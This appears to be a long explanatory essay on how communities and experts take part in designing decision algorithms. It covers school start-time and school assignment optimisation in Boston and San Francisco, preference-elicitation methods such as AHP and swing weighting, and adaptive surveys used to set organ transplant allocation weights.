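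Parents objected that early finishes would force them to pay for more after-school care, and some faced three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December, about two weeks after the vote, the superintendent dropped the plan. In a letter to families quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), he explained that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. Boston kept its new bus routes and gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

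One father had a child at an elementary school whose start time was due to move from 9:30 to 7:15. He told the Mission Hill Gazette that other parents there remembered only general survey questions, none about particular times (*BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, 2018). The survey did list particular times, including 7:15. Perhaps those parents never received it, or filled it in without connecting it to a plan for their own school.

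Ito helped write a newspaper article against the plan but changed his mind after meeting the MIT team. He thinks people would have judged the new schedule to be better overall if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising. Goodman also wishes families had been able to try out the model while it was still a draft, but she concedes that too many of them might have found the change unacceptable however well it was explained. The superintendent's letter is more consistent with her doubt than with Ito's view. Families cared a great deal about their routines, and the plan gave routines little weight. As Goodman points out, the software could have penalised change more heavily, though the schedule would then have been somewhat less equitable. Most families learned that someone had chosen these weights only when they saw the resulting schedule.

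### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, this time with Zhen Lian. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes the result as the first change of school start times in the United States to be driven by optimisation. The researchers looked for timetables that were good enough rather than the best. UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules* explains that a simpler estimate of bus costs reduced the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The researchers narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand affordable timetables and provided a spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick the constraints they cared about and see the best remaining options.

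| | Boston's plan (2017) | San Francisco's change (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to act | The district's own aims | A state law on later starts for older students |
| Schools with a new start time | 84% | 62% of the 127 that the district counted |
| Largest moves | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Notice before the new times began | About nine months | Under three months |
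| Outcome | Withdrawn in two weeks | In force from August 2021 |

The San Francisco figures come from the announcement by the city's school district, SFUSD (2021), which put the saving at about $3 million a year; the researchers put it at more than $5 million. Besides the spreadsheet, the district had the advantages of a legal deadline, smaller moves, and families with no settled routine to lose, because its schools had been teaching remotely.

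It is also unclear whether families had more influence than in Boston. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents and principals among those who used the San Francisco tools. But the summary by Delarue and colleagues mentions only policymakers, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) refers to district leaders. In spring 2022, about eight months after introducing the three start times, SFUSD asked elementary and K-8 families and staff for their views on them (SFUSD, 2022). On this evidence, San Francisco improved how officials explore options, but may not have improved public participation.

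The later survey went fairly well for the district, with a majority approving, according to the researchers. *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis from Georgia Tech, counts 6,304 responses, so the figure of about 27,000 parents and staff that Delarue and colleagues give may be the number of people invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5. Among parents, it was 4.09 for those who got their first choice of the three times, 2.73 for those who got their second and 1.84 for those who got their third. The buses still required some schools to open at times their families disliked.

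Drossman and colleagues have since tested a conversational version of the spreadsheet on a simplified problem with ten schools. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with hidden preferences, and talked to an assistant that could run the optimiser. The assistant reached the best timetable for its partner in 65% of full conversations, but in only 17% of single exchanges, even when the partner tried to say everything relevant at the start. This supports showing people draft results and asking again, which Boston did not do. However, each conversation sought the best timetable for one simulated stakeholder, whereas a district has to choose a single timetable for everyone.

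### Who answers

Open invitations are inexpensive and attract people who care about the subject, often because they know it well, but they favour people with spare time and strong feelings. Boston surveyed parents across the district, yet Bertsimas and colleagues found lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged students. They could not tell whether richer and poorer households wanted different school start times for their younger children. In San Francisco's survey, response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others, and satisfaction was slightly lower at schools with higher rates.

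Protesters select themselves even more strongly. The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the Boston protest in which nearly everyone was white, in a school system where about 15% of families are. The photograph is poor evidence of what the absent families thought, so it doesn't establish that privileged parents defeated a plan the rest wanted. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. Three community groups told the district that its decision was "not racially equitable", in a letter quoted in Metro's *BPS to reconsider new school start times after parent backlash*.

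In targeted recruitment, organisers approach the people whom a decision affects most, or those whom an open call would miss. Participatory designers often seek out marginalised groups. But the organisers then decide who counts as affected and who can speak for whom. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues analysed, and in 47 they relied on what they presumed about a person's or group's background. One researcher admitted to starting with the people who were easy to contact and leaving out those whom the system was supposed to benefit. WeBuildAI had a similar gap, because staff of recipient organisations stood in for pantry clients.

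Selection by lot takes the choice away from the organisers and gives everyone on the list the same chance of being picked. Ito suggests that Boston could have used deliberative polling, in which a statistically representative group of residents debates a policy for several days. Many people drawn will decline, though, and those who accept may be more confident or less busy than those who don't. Organisers can correct for this with quotas, but only for traits they think to record. Small panels can also miss small groups. If 5% of families have a child who uses a wheelchair, a panel of twelve drawn at random has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including none of them.

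Survey companies keep online panels of people who are paid to answer questions. They can supply thousands of responses within days, matched to the population by age, sex and region, which suits an organiser who wants to know how the wider public sees a trade-off. But panel members usually have nothing at stake, and they lack local knowledge, such as whether a particular school's after-school club is already full. Panels also leave out people who never sign up for surveys, whatever quotas are used.

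The level of the decision should influence the method. When people are drawing up the goals, one participant can add a factor that everyone else forgot, so it matters more to include people in unusual circumstances than to match the makeup of the population. Matching the population matters much more once the organisers average weights or count votes.

### How group sizes become voting weights

If an organiser averages everyone's answers and gives each person one vote, each group's influence depends on how many of its members turned up, even though the method looks neutral. WeBuildAI avoided this problem by giving each group a fixed share of the vote, so an extra donor would have diluted only the other donors' votes.

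For Boston's preference score, by contrast, the district decided that a parent's rating should count twice as much as a staff member's. If that ratio applies to each response, parents have 80% of the influence at a school where 40 parents and 20 staff reply. At a school where 10 parents and 20 staff reply, they have half, although nobody decided that parents there should matter less. To make the results more stable at schools with few responses, Bertsimas and colleagues added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of parents across the city. At a school where only three real parents replied, half of the parental influence therefore came from the citywide average.

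When the researchers combined the schools, they weighted each by its enrolment. This kept a school with a low response rate from losing its share of the total, but it gave that whole share to the few who had replied. If one school has 900 pupils and 20 replies, and another has 300 pupils and 60 replies, each parent who answered at the larger school has nine times the influence of one at the smaller, leaving aside staff and imaginary parents. The steps in this calculation may all be justified, but a parent filling in the survey could not have known about any of them.

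### How much participants can usually change

Delgado and colleagues drew their 80 projects from papers at the main computing and AI conferences, and coded each by which decisions were open to stakeholders and how they took part.

| What the projects did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved stakeholders in the user interface | 80 |
| Elicited preferences or values, for example through surveys, interviews or role-play | 68 |
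| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved stakeholders in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the model, its features, the objective function or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Kept community stakeholders involved throughout | 3 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is hard to interpret because the researchers looked only for AI projects. If a community had persuaded a team to drop the idea, there would probably have been no paper. The two eights matter more, because in nine projects out of ten participants had no input on what the algorithm should optimise.

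Time and money explain much of this. The researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed described short grants, company targets and legal rules about who may take part. They could often discuss with stakeholders how an organisation would use AI, but not whether it would use it. One said that participation could mean two hours of someone's time, but that this was still better than nothing.

Critics warn that organisers can consult people on a minor point and then cite the consultation in defence of the whole decision. Delgado and colleagues use the term pseudo-participation for processes in which people only select or evaluate options that others have defined. Sloane and colleagues separate participation as work, as consultation and as justice, which makes it harder to pass one off as another. Birhane and colleagues point out that there is no agreed minimum standard for judging a participatory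 method. In Boston, when parents protested, the district cited its meetings, its website and a survey with more than 10,000 responses as outreach, although officials had decided not to maximise the preferences expressed in that survey. WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times, parents push back* (2017) noted that respondents had overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30.

Modest consultation is also defensible, because a small change in one weight can redirect a donation or move a school, and participants can bring about such a change in an afternoon without owning the project. Delgado and colleagues do not argue that every project should hand control to its stakeholders. Boston's survey was a real consultation too, since the district might well have used the preference score if parents had agreed with one another. A two-hour consultation should be judged by whether it concerns something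 that can alter the result, and whether the organisers later claim more for it than that. A survey about the colour of a dashboard, for example, does harm only if someone presents it as public consent to the algorithm.

Anyone judging a particular process could ask the following:

1. Could participants have stopped the project, and what would the organisers have done if they had tried?
2. Did participants add or remove a goal, or did they only weigh goals from a finished list?
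3. Did they see what the system would do to them, in a form as concrete as a start time for their own child's school, while there was still time to change it?
4. Who declined, dropped out or never received an invitation, and did anyone go back to ask them?
5. What share of the final result did each group control, and who set that share?
6. Would different answers have led to a different decision? Analysts can often check this by running the system again with equal weights, or with one group's answers removed.
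7. If officials overruled the participants, did they have to say so publicly and give reasons?

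## Asking people about trade-offs

Once organisers have decided which choices are open and who will answer, they have to decide how to ask, and the format can change the answer. In the food donation study, one employee stressed travel time when she compared recipients but poverty when she wrote rules. Much of the research on formats concerns the allocation of donor organs, where people might care about how urgently a patient needs a transplant, how long they would live afterwards and how far the organ has to travel.

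| Format | Example | Effort | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two cases | Should patient A or patient B get this kidney? | Each question is easy, but analysts need dozens | The trade-offs a person makes in concrete cases | Analysts may mistake how often one patient wins for how much it matters |
| Ranking | Put urgency, survival and distance in order | Low | The order of priorities | It hides the gaps between places |
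| Direct weights | Share 100 points among the three | Low | Weights, at once | People may ignore how much each factor varies |
| AHP ratings | How much more important is urgency than survival, from 1 to 9? | One question per pair of factors | Weights, and a measure of contradiction | It turns words such as "moderately" into exact ratios |
| Comparing overall outcomes | Would you accept more deaths on the waiting list for more years of life per organ? | Each question is demanding | How people value results | People may not grasp the figures, and cannot see individual patients |

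Dividing up the points takes a minute, but as with the pantry scores, a weight means little without the range of the scale. Giving distance 20 of the 100 points may be too much if every patient lives within 50 kilometres of the donor, and too little if some live 2,000 kilometres away. Swing weighting solves this by stating the range. Respondents imagine an option that is as bad as possible on every factor, pick the factor they would most like to move from worst to best, and rate the other improvements against that one.

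Researchers on a European project about care for people with several chronic illnesses used both swing weighting and choices between imaginary care programmes. They explain in *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* that both methods make people give something up, whereas someone who rates one factor at a time can call everything important. Because comparing whole programmes is tiring, the researchers used these comparisons only for a core set of outcomes and applied swing weighting to the full list.

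The two formats can give different results. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium answered both kinds of question about treatments. Survival came first either way, but the overall rankings differed significantly, and the choices between treatments produced more unequal weights. The conversion into weights may explain part of the difference. The study calculated the swing weights from the order of the factors alone, so three factors always get 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, even if the respondent thinks the first two are almost equally important.

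Most of the patients found both tasks easy, so ease doesn't show which weights are right. People also don't necessarily prefer the simplest format. Participants in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* rated five methods on a scale from 1 to 5. They found direct weighting less complex (1.7) than PAPRIKA (2.1), a method that has people rank pairs of options, but felt less able to express with it which treatment they preferred (3.3 against 4.0).

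### The analytic hierarchy process by hand

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, respondents compare factors two at a time. A rating of 1 means both are equally important. *Identification and prioritization of barriers to the implementation*, a study of asset management in healthcare, labels 3 as moderate importance of one factor over the other, 5 as strong, 7 as very strong and 9 as extreme. Fractions reverse the direction, so 1/3 means the second factor is moderately more important.

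Suppose a respondent rates urgency over survival at 3, urgency over distance at 6 and survival over distance at 2. An analyst enters these ratings in a grid, with their reciprocals on the other side of the diagonal.

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.62 | 0.67 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
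| Distance | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides each root by the sum of all three, 3.93. (Saaty's own method uses the grid's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three factors.) These ratings are perfectly consistent, because the respondent rated urgency three times as important as survival, survival twice as important as distance, and urgency six times as important as distance, which is the product of the first two ratings.

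If the last rating were 1/2 instead, the respondent would be saying that distance matters twice as much as survival, although the first two ratings imply the opposite. The calculation would still return weights of 0.68 for urgency, 0.14 for survival and 0.18 for distance, which look as reasonable as the first set.

Analysts could miss such contradictions, so they check for them with a consistency ratio. They multiply each rating in the urgency row by the weight of its column, add up the results and divide by the weight of urgency. Consistent ratings of three factors give exactly 3, but these give about 3.22. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 gives 0.11. Dividing that by 0.58, the average for randomly filled grids of three factors, gives a ratio of about 0.19. This is above the usual limit of 0.1, which *Construction and Optimization of an Ecological Security Pattern* used when it applied AHP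 to a Chinese river basin.

A low consistency ratio shows only that the ratings agree with one another. Someone who says "moderately more important" may mean about one and a half times as important, but the method counts it as three times. The scale also stops at 9. A respondent who rates urgency over survival at 5 and survival over distance at 3 would need a 15 for urgency over distance. Using 9 instead raises the weight of distance from 0.05 to 0.07, and the ratings still pass the consistency check.

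### The 2022 kidney exercise

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the rules for allocating donor organs in the United States, wanted to replace rigid categories of patients with a single score made up of weighted attributes. It used AHP in three consultations, on lungs, kidneys and pancreases, and planned to cover livers and hearts next (Alcorn, *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP*). Larkin (2022) reports the kidney results in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*.

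For eight weeks, anyone could go to the network's website and compare eight attributes in 28 possible pairs. The website presented each attribute as a type of patient. Urgency ranked first overall and nearness to the donor last. The order of the others in this table follows from which attribute participants favoured in each pair.

| Place | Attribute | Patient described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medical urgency | Has no remaining way to receive dialysis |
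| 2 | Candidate biology | Is extremely difficult to match |
| 3–4 | Access for children | Is under 18 |
| 3–4 | Prior living donor | Once donated an organ |
| 5 | Survival after transplant | Is an excellent match for a long-lasting kidney |
| 6 | Waiting time | Has waited 10 to 15 years |
| 7 | Safety net | Needs a kidney after a liver transplant |
| 8 | Placement efficiency | Lives a short drive from the donor hospital |

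Of the 431 participants, 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1% belonged to the category of general public and other. Most of the rest worked elsewhere in transplantation, medicine or research. The network promoted the exercise at its own regional and committee meetings, so this mix is unsurprising. Larkin warns that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and that the committee should read the comments alongside the ratings. She also gives a version of the results that weights six groups equally. This reduces the dominance of hospital staff but gives the smallest group, about four people, a sixth of the total weight.

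Four days after the exercise opened, the network changed the wording to clarify that participants should compare the nearby patient with one so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Anyone who had already answered may have pictured a much smaller difference in distance.

AHP asks people to compare two attributes with all else equal. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) objects that this assumption is often clinically unsound because the factors are correlated. Participants' comments on the kidney exercise support this objection. One participant refused to weigh children against patients with good expected survival, because a child would normally be expected to survive longer. Others favoured the patient who had waited longest, reasoning that long waits raise the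 risk of death. Several said that distance mattered more for lower-quality kidneys, which tolerate travel badly, so they could not give distance a single weight.

In principle, people should be told to hold all else equal, because a weight in a sum should capture what one factor adds when the others stay the same. But this instruction is hard to follow. If someone prefers to give a kidney to a child because it will last longer, and the score also awards points for long survival, the same reason counts twice. Asking people to compare two fully described patients avoids some of this, since the question can state each patient's age, health and waiting time.

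### Choosing between patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) took that approach to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. The researchers wanted to break these ties using values elicited from the public.

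The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred workers first listed characteristics that ought or ought not to count. The three most popular were age, health problems linked to behaviour, and other health problems. Age had 80 mentions in favour, probably helped by its use as an example in the instructions. Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. These characteristics give eight profiles, which make 28 pairs. Every worker judged all 28 pairs, and the whole survey took seven minutes on average.

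This is decision-level elicitation, since each question asks which single case to favour. Freedman and colleagues summarised the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the random utility model in WeBuildAI. It gives each profile a score so that the chance of choosing i over j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first patient about 81% of the time. This doesn't mean that the first patient's transplant matters four times as much. If everyone thought the first patient only slightly more deserving, everyone would still choose that patient, and the gap between the scores would be enormous.

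Freedman and colleagues recognised this problem and used the scores only to break ties. They had not asked people whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so their algorithm always maximised the number of transplants first. In simulations of five years of matching, it found a kidney for about 62% of patients, the same as without the scores, but it matched patients with the highest-scoring profile almost twice as often as those with the lowest. The researchers then replaced the scores with eight evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results hardly changed, because when scores only break ties, almost only their order matters. Weights that could override the number of transplants would have to be chosen much more carefully.

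The simulations also showed a consequence that none of the workers had considered. The 28 questions did not mention blood type, but almost all the change fell on pairs that were already hard to match, such as those in which the patient had blood type O. An older heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type lost very little, while a similar patient with type O lost much of their chance of being matched.

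### Means and ends

Anagnostides and colleagues conclude from problems like these that organisers should ask about ends and leave the means to computers. Ends are the results people want from the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. Means are the rules that produce those results, including the points for each attribute and the choice between two patients. To answer a question about means well, a person has to predict what happens when a rule repeats the same choice thousands of times. For example, a rule that always favours the sickest may send many organs to people who will live only a short time afterwards, even though the sicker patient may seem the obvious one to save in a single pair.

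Choices between single cases cannot reveal some of the things people want. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) discusses priorities about a rule as a whole, such as spreading harm proportionally across groups. For example, someone might want two regions to receive equal numbers of donor hearts. To choose between a patient in the north and one in the south, they would need to know which region is behind, and the question does not tell them. If they average over the possibilities, the reasons for favouring each region cancel out, and their answer reveals nothing about their wish for equal shares. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons between single cases cannot detect the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the analyst suspects they exist.

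Living donors are a harder case for the argument. Anagnostides and colleagues mention a survey on heart allocation that gave 13.9% of the weight to patients who had once donated an organ. They suggest that the weight should be zero if the pool of patients is fixed, but that a positive weight may encourage people to donate. Some participants in the kidney exercise reasoned the same way. But one living donor wrote that the system had promised them priority, and that lowering it now would be "acting in bad faith". Keeping a promise is a reason to treat one person in a particular way, whatever the effect on the totals. Organisers could add the transplant rate of past donors to the list of outcomes, but only if someone had told them it mattered.

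Asking people about ends also leaves modellers to predict what each policy would do, and respondents have no way to check those predictions.

### Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers

Questions about whole systems are tiring to answer, so each one needs to reveal as much as possible. In the pantry example, if each comparison halves the remaining range, five are enough to narrow the weight on need to within 1/32, or about 0.03. A questionnaire written in advance would need 31 questions, one for each possible boundary, to guarantee the same precision.

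Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested this kind of adaptive questioning on 193 Mechanical Turk workers. The questions were about which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds when there are too few. The researchers simulated 25 policies with British data from 2020 and described each by its results, including years of life saved and, for six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed. The 25 policies make 300 possible pairs.

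Vayanos, Ye and McElfresh designed the method for decisions such as allocating housing to homeless people, and describe it in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020). The program keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far, with some allowance for error. For each possible next question, it calculates how good a recommendation it could still guarantee given the least helpful reply and the least favourable weights. It then selects the question with the best guarantee. It does not try to determine weights that would make no difference to the recommendation.

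Each worker answered ten questions chosen in this way and ten chosen at random, with some puzzles in between to clear their memory. Half answered the random ones first. They then chose between the two policies that their two sets of answers had produced. Ninety-four preferred the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 the one from the random questions, while 38 had no preference, in some cases because both policies were the same. The advantage is clear but moderate, and random questions are a weak baseline. Johnston and colleagues also point out that neither policy was necessarily the worker's favourite among the 25.

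Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, because that answer also gives information about their weights. However, adaptive methods depend heavily on early answers, so a person's unstable answers can make the program's estimate of their weights inaccurate.

### An outcome-level study of heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used adaptive questions to choose goals for the whole American heart transplant system. Zilberstein and colleagues did not ask about individual patients. Their respondents saw two sets of national results and chose one, or marked the pair as too close to call. One pair looked like this:

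| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who receive a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

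The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people. Option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities.

The researchers assumed that a weighted sum describes each person's preferences, and justified this by proving that arbitrary preferences can require exponentially many questions. In the proof, each person is satisfied only by strong results on particular sets of half the goals. With six goals, for example, one person might accept goals 1, 2 and 3 together, or 2, 4 and 6, and no other combination. Knowing whether someone accepts one combination doesn't help predict whether they accept another, so finding an outcome that satisfies two such people can mean asking about a large share of all the combinations. There are 252 ways to choose five goals from ten, and 184,756 ways to choose ten from twenty.

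Six goals, however, have only 20 halves (sets of three), so the theorem alone is a weak reason to use a weighted sum here. A better reason is that weighted sums predicted people's answers fairly well. Each respondent answered ten extra questions at the end, and their weights correctly predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding the pairs they had called too close. Language models given people's earlier answers and written explanations did no better.

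In the first of two phases, the program picks each pair to cut through the middle of the sets of weights that still fit the answers. This works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will take. If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, the program starts a second phase, which has a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions.

For this phase the program uses a list of millions of imaginary results, each represented as an arrow of the same length. A person's favourite is the one whose proportions match their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. In each round, the program removes the candidates that earlier answers have ruled out, draws a small sample from the rest and asks enough questions to rank the sample. The ranking often proves that other candidates cannot be the favourite. If people answer without error, each round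 removes at least half of the list on average.

Respondents needed between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average, not counting the final ten. In simulations, even 250 randomly chosen questions did not reach the same precision.

The 26 people who finished came from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, and 16 were 35 or younger. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average. The researchers note that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the country, but the respondents did not represent those centres.

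### How much the elicited weights improved the policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a program to allocate hearts accordingly. They simulated allocation from April to December 2019 using real patient and donor records. The table compares four policies. The second gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and the last uses advance knowledge of which donors and patients will appear.

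| | Average weight | Current policy | Most life years | Elicited weights | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival for a year on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate in disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
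| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score as a share of the best | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy achieves 0.95 of the best score possible in hindsight, and the current one 0.66. Part of this gap exists because the researchers trained the new policy to maximise the score, while the committees behind the current one had never seen the score. If 26 other people had supplied the weights, a policy trained on their answers would have had the same advantage.

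However, the new policy does better than the current one on five of the six results and worse only on distance, so the improvement is not just an effect of the scoring. With the study's scales, and the other five goals weighted equally, distance would need about 45% of the total weight for the current policy to come out ahead. Almost any group of respondents would therefore have favoured the new policy, so the comparison is a poor test of whether these weights were right. The test of WeBuildAI on past food donations had the same weakness.

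The life-years policy is a more informative comparison because it needs no survey, and it already scores 0.92. Using the elicited weights adds 0.03, mostly by raising the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%, but reduces the years of life gained per heart by about a tenth of a year. Accepting that trade-off is a choice about values, and the survey results are a reason for making it. However, years of life account for about nine-tenths of the new policy's gain over the current policy's score of 0.66. Some of that gain may be illusory, because statistical models estimate the years of life and the new policy selects patients with high estimates, including some that are too high.

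The ratios also depend on where the scales start. The researchers started the scale for waiting-list survival at 50%. Starting it at zero, with each percentage point worth as much as before, would raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.79 without changing any patient's outcome. The difference in score between the two policies would stay the same, so it is safer to quote than the ratio.

### Whether lay people can judge a whole system

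The evidence that people can answer such questions well is thin. The people who began the heart survey were unusually well educated, yet nearly half left before the end. The COVID-19 workers compared policies that were each described by 14 figures. They spent an average of six and a half minutes on 21 comparisons and three puzzles, which leaves less than 19 seconds per comparison. Their final choices show that their answers contained some information about what they wanted, but many workers can hardly have weighed every figure.

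Predictable answers do not settle the matter either, because someone who looks only at years of life and ignores the rest will be easy to predict. In the heart study, the two results at the top of the screen received the largest average weights and the one at the bottom the smallest. This may reflect real priorities, since most people would put survival before mileage, or it may partly reflect where people stopped reading. Showing each person the rows in a different order would help separate these explanations.

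Another difficulty is that respondents saw much larger differences than the policies produced. The example pair compared waiting-list survival of 53.5% and 67.4%, but in the simulation the four policies' survival rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The researchers deliberately asked about hypothetical results so that they could reuse the weights when medicine or the rules change. As a result, respondents put more than a quarter of their weight on a goal that hardly distinguished the policies, and worked through trade-offs that nobody currently faces. The COVID-19 study avoided this by showing only the simulated results of policies that a hospital could adopt, but its weights may be less useful once the available policies change.

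Lay people are probably better at judging a particular patient's case than a national transplant rate, and patients and nurses may notice details that a table of totals leaves out. Organisers could therefore use individual cases to check people's answers about outcomes. After computing a policy from someone's weights, they could show that person several patients the policy would pass over and ask whether those decisions seem acceptable. The person might object because they don't see the wider consequences, but the objection might also reveal a wrong weight or a goal missing from the list.

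## When people reject every option they are offered

A person can rank options while disliking all of them, and an algorithm that receives only the ranking cannot detect the dislike. San Francisco's school district used such an algorithm to assign children to schools, based on rankings that families submitted. Robertson and Salehi used this system to argue that collecting preferences is too narrow a form of participation, and that it serves people worst when they have the most to object to.

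### San Francisco's school lottery

From 2011, families applying to the city's public elementary schools could rank as many of the 72 as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to seats. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, identify it as a variant of a method called top trading cycles, which works like this:

1. Each school puts its applicants in order of priority. Siblings of current pupils come first, then children from the areas with the lowest test scores, then children who live nearby. A random draw breaks ties.
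2. Each child points to their favourite school among those with seats left, and each school points to the remaining child with the highest priority.
3. The pointers always form at least one loop. Every child in a loop gets a seat at the school they pointed to, and the next round begins without them.

Suppose Ana has top priority at school 1 but prefers school 2, while Ben has top priority at school 2 but prefers school 1. The pointers run from Ana to school 2, to Ben, to school 1 and back to Ana, so the two children swap and each gets the school they prefer. In theory, no family can gain by submitting a false ranking, but parents still traded tactics online, and none of the 13 whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed felt they understood the algorithm. Parents call it "the lottery", although it uses chance only to break ties.

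The district had hoped that citywide choice would reduce segregation, but by 2018 segregation had risen, and many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. This was partly because the algorithm satisfied families' rankings as far as the seats allowed, without optimising for the mix of pupils in each school. For example, if two schools have 100 seats each, and 100 richer families all rank one school first while 100 poorer families all rank the other first, every child gets their first choice, but one school takes only richer children and the other only poorer children. Robertson and Salehi report that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

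The district tried to help disadvantaged children by giving priority to applicants from areas with low test scores. Among the 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017, 96% of those with this priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. Yet the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% for the other children. The average for their neighbourhood schools was 31.6%, so they closed about half of the gap with other children. Priority can only raise a child's chance of getting into a school that the family ranked highly, and many families had reasons not to rank the highest-scoring schools.

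Some of the reasons were practical. There were few school bus routes, and one parent without a car described having to take a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain. Another compared touring schools to a full-time job. White, well-off parents said their friends all favoured the same few schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council reported that Black pupils still faced racism in racially diverse classrooms, which could make a high-scoring school across the city less attractive. The interviews offer little direct evidence about poorer families, since every household that gave its background included a parent with a bachelor's degree.

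### A request with no place on the form

The parents' council criticised the system for pushing children out of their communities to find a good education. Instead of easier access to distant schools, it wanted the district to create strong programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods and protect local children's places in them. Parents cannot express that request by ranking the 72 existing schools. A mother who wants her local school to improve can rank it as it is or rank a better one across the city. If she ranks the distant school first, the district records demand for that school.

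Her answer could even work against her. Robertson and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist Parag Pathak that districts use such demand data to decide which schools need help and which to close. A family that reluctantly sends its child elsewhere would then strengthen the case for closing the school it had hoped would improve. The missing preference did appear in the district's own consultation. SFUSD's *Community Engagement* reports that most families would prefer a school close to home, all else equal, but that many would not accept one unless they thought it was good.

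Robertson and Salehi conclude more broadly that rankings represent families unequally, because a ranking is much better at expressing the wishes of families who are happy with some of the existing schools than those of families who are happy with none. They borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people in a failing organisation can speak up, leave, or stay and hope. A ranking lets families speak up only a little, because it shows which schools they prefer but not why. Only richer families can leave for a private school, and those who do are missing from the data. In 2026 the school board asked staff for a plan to reach families who had left the district or had never applied, according to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap*.

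It seems fair to defend the algorithm on the grounds that its job is to divide up existing seats, and that decisions about improving schools belong in the budget. This defence is less convincing for the district, because many parents dealt with the enrolment system only by submitting a ranking, and a high rate of first choices is easily mistaken for satisfaction. In March 2026, SFUSD (2026) announced that 69% of children entering kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade had got their first choice, and called the results the most predictable on record. Seven months later, the board voted to end the system for elementary schools.

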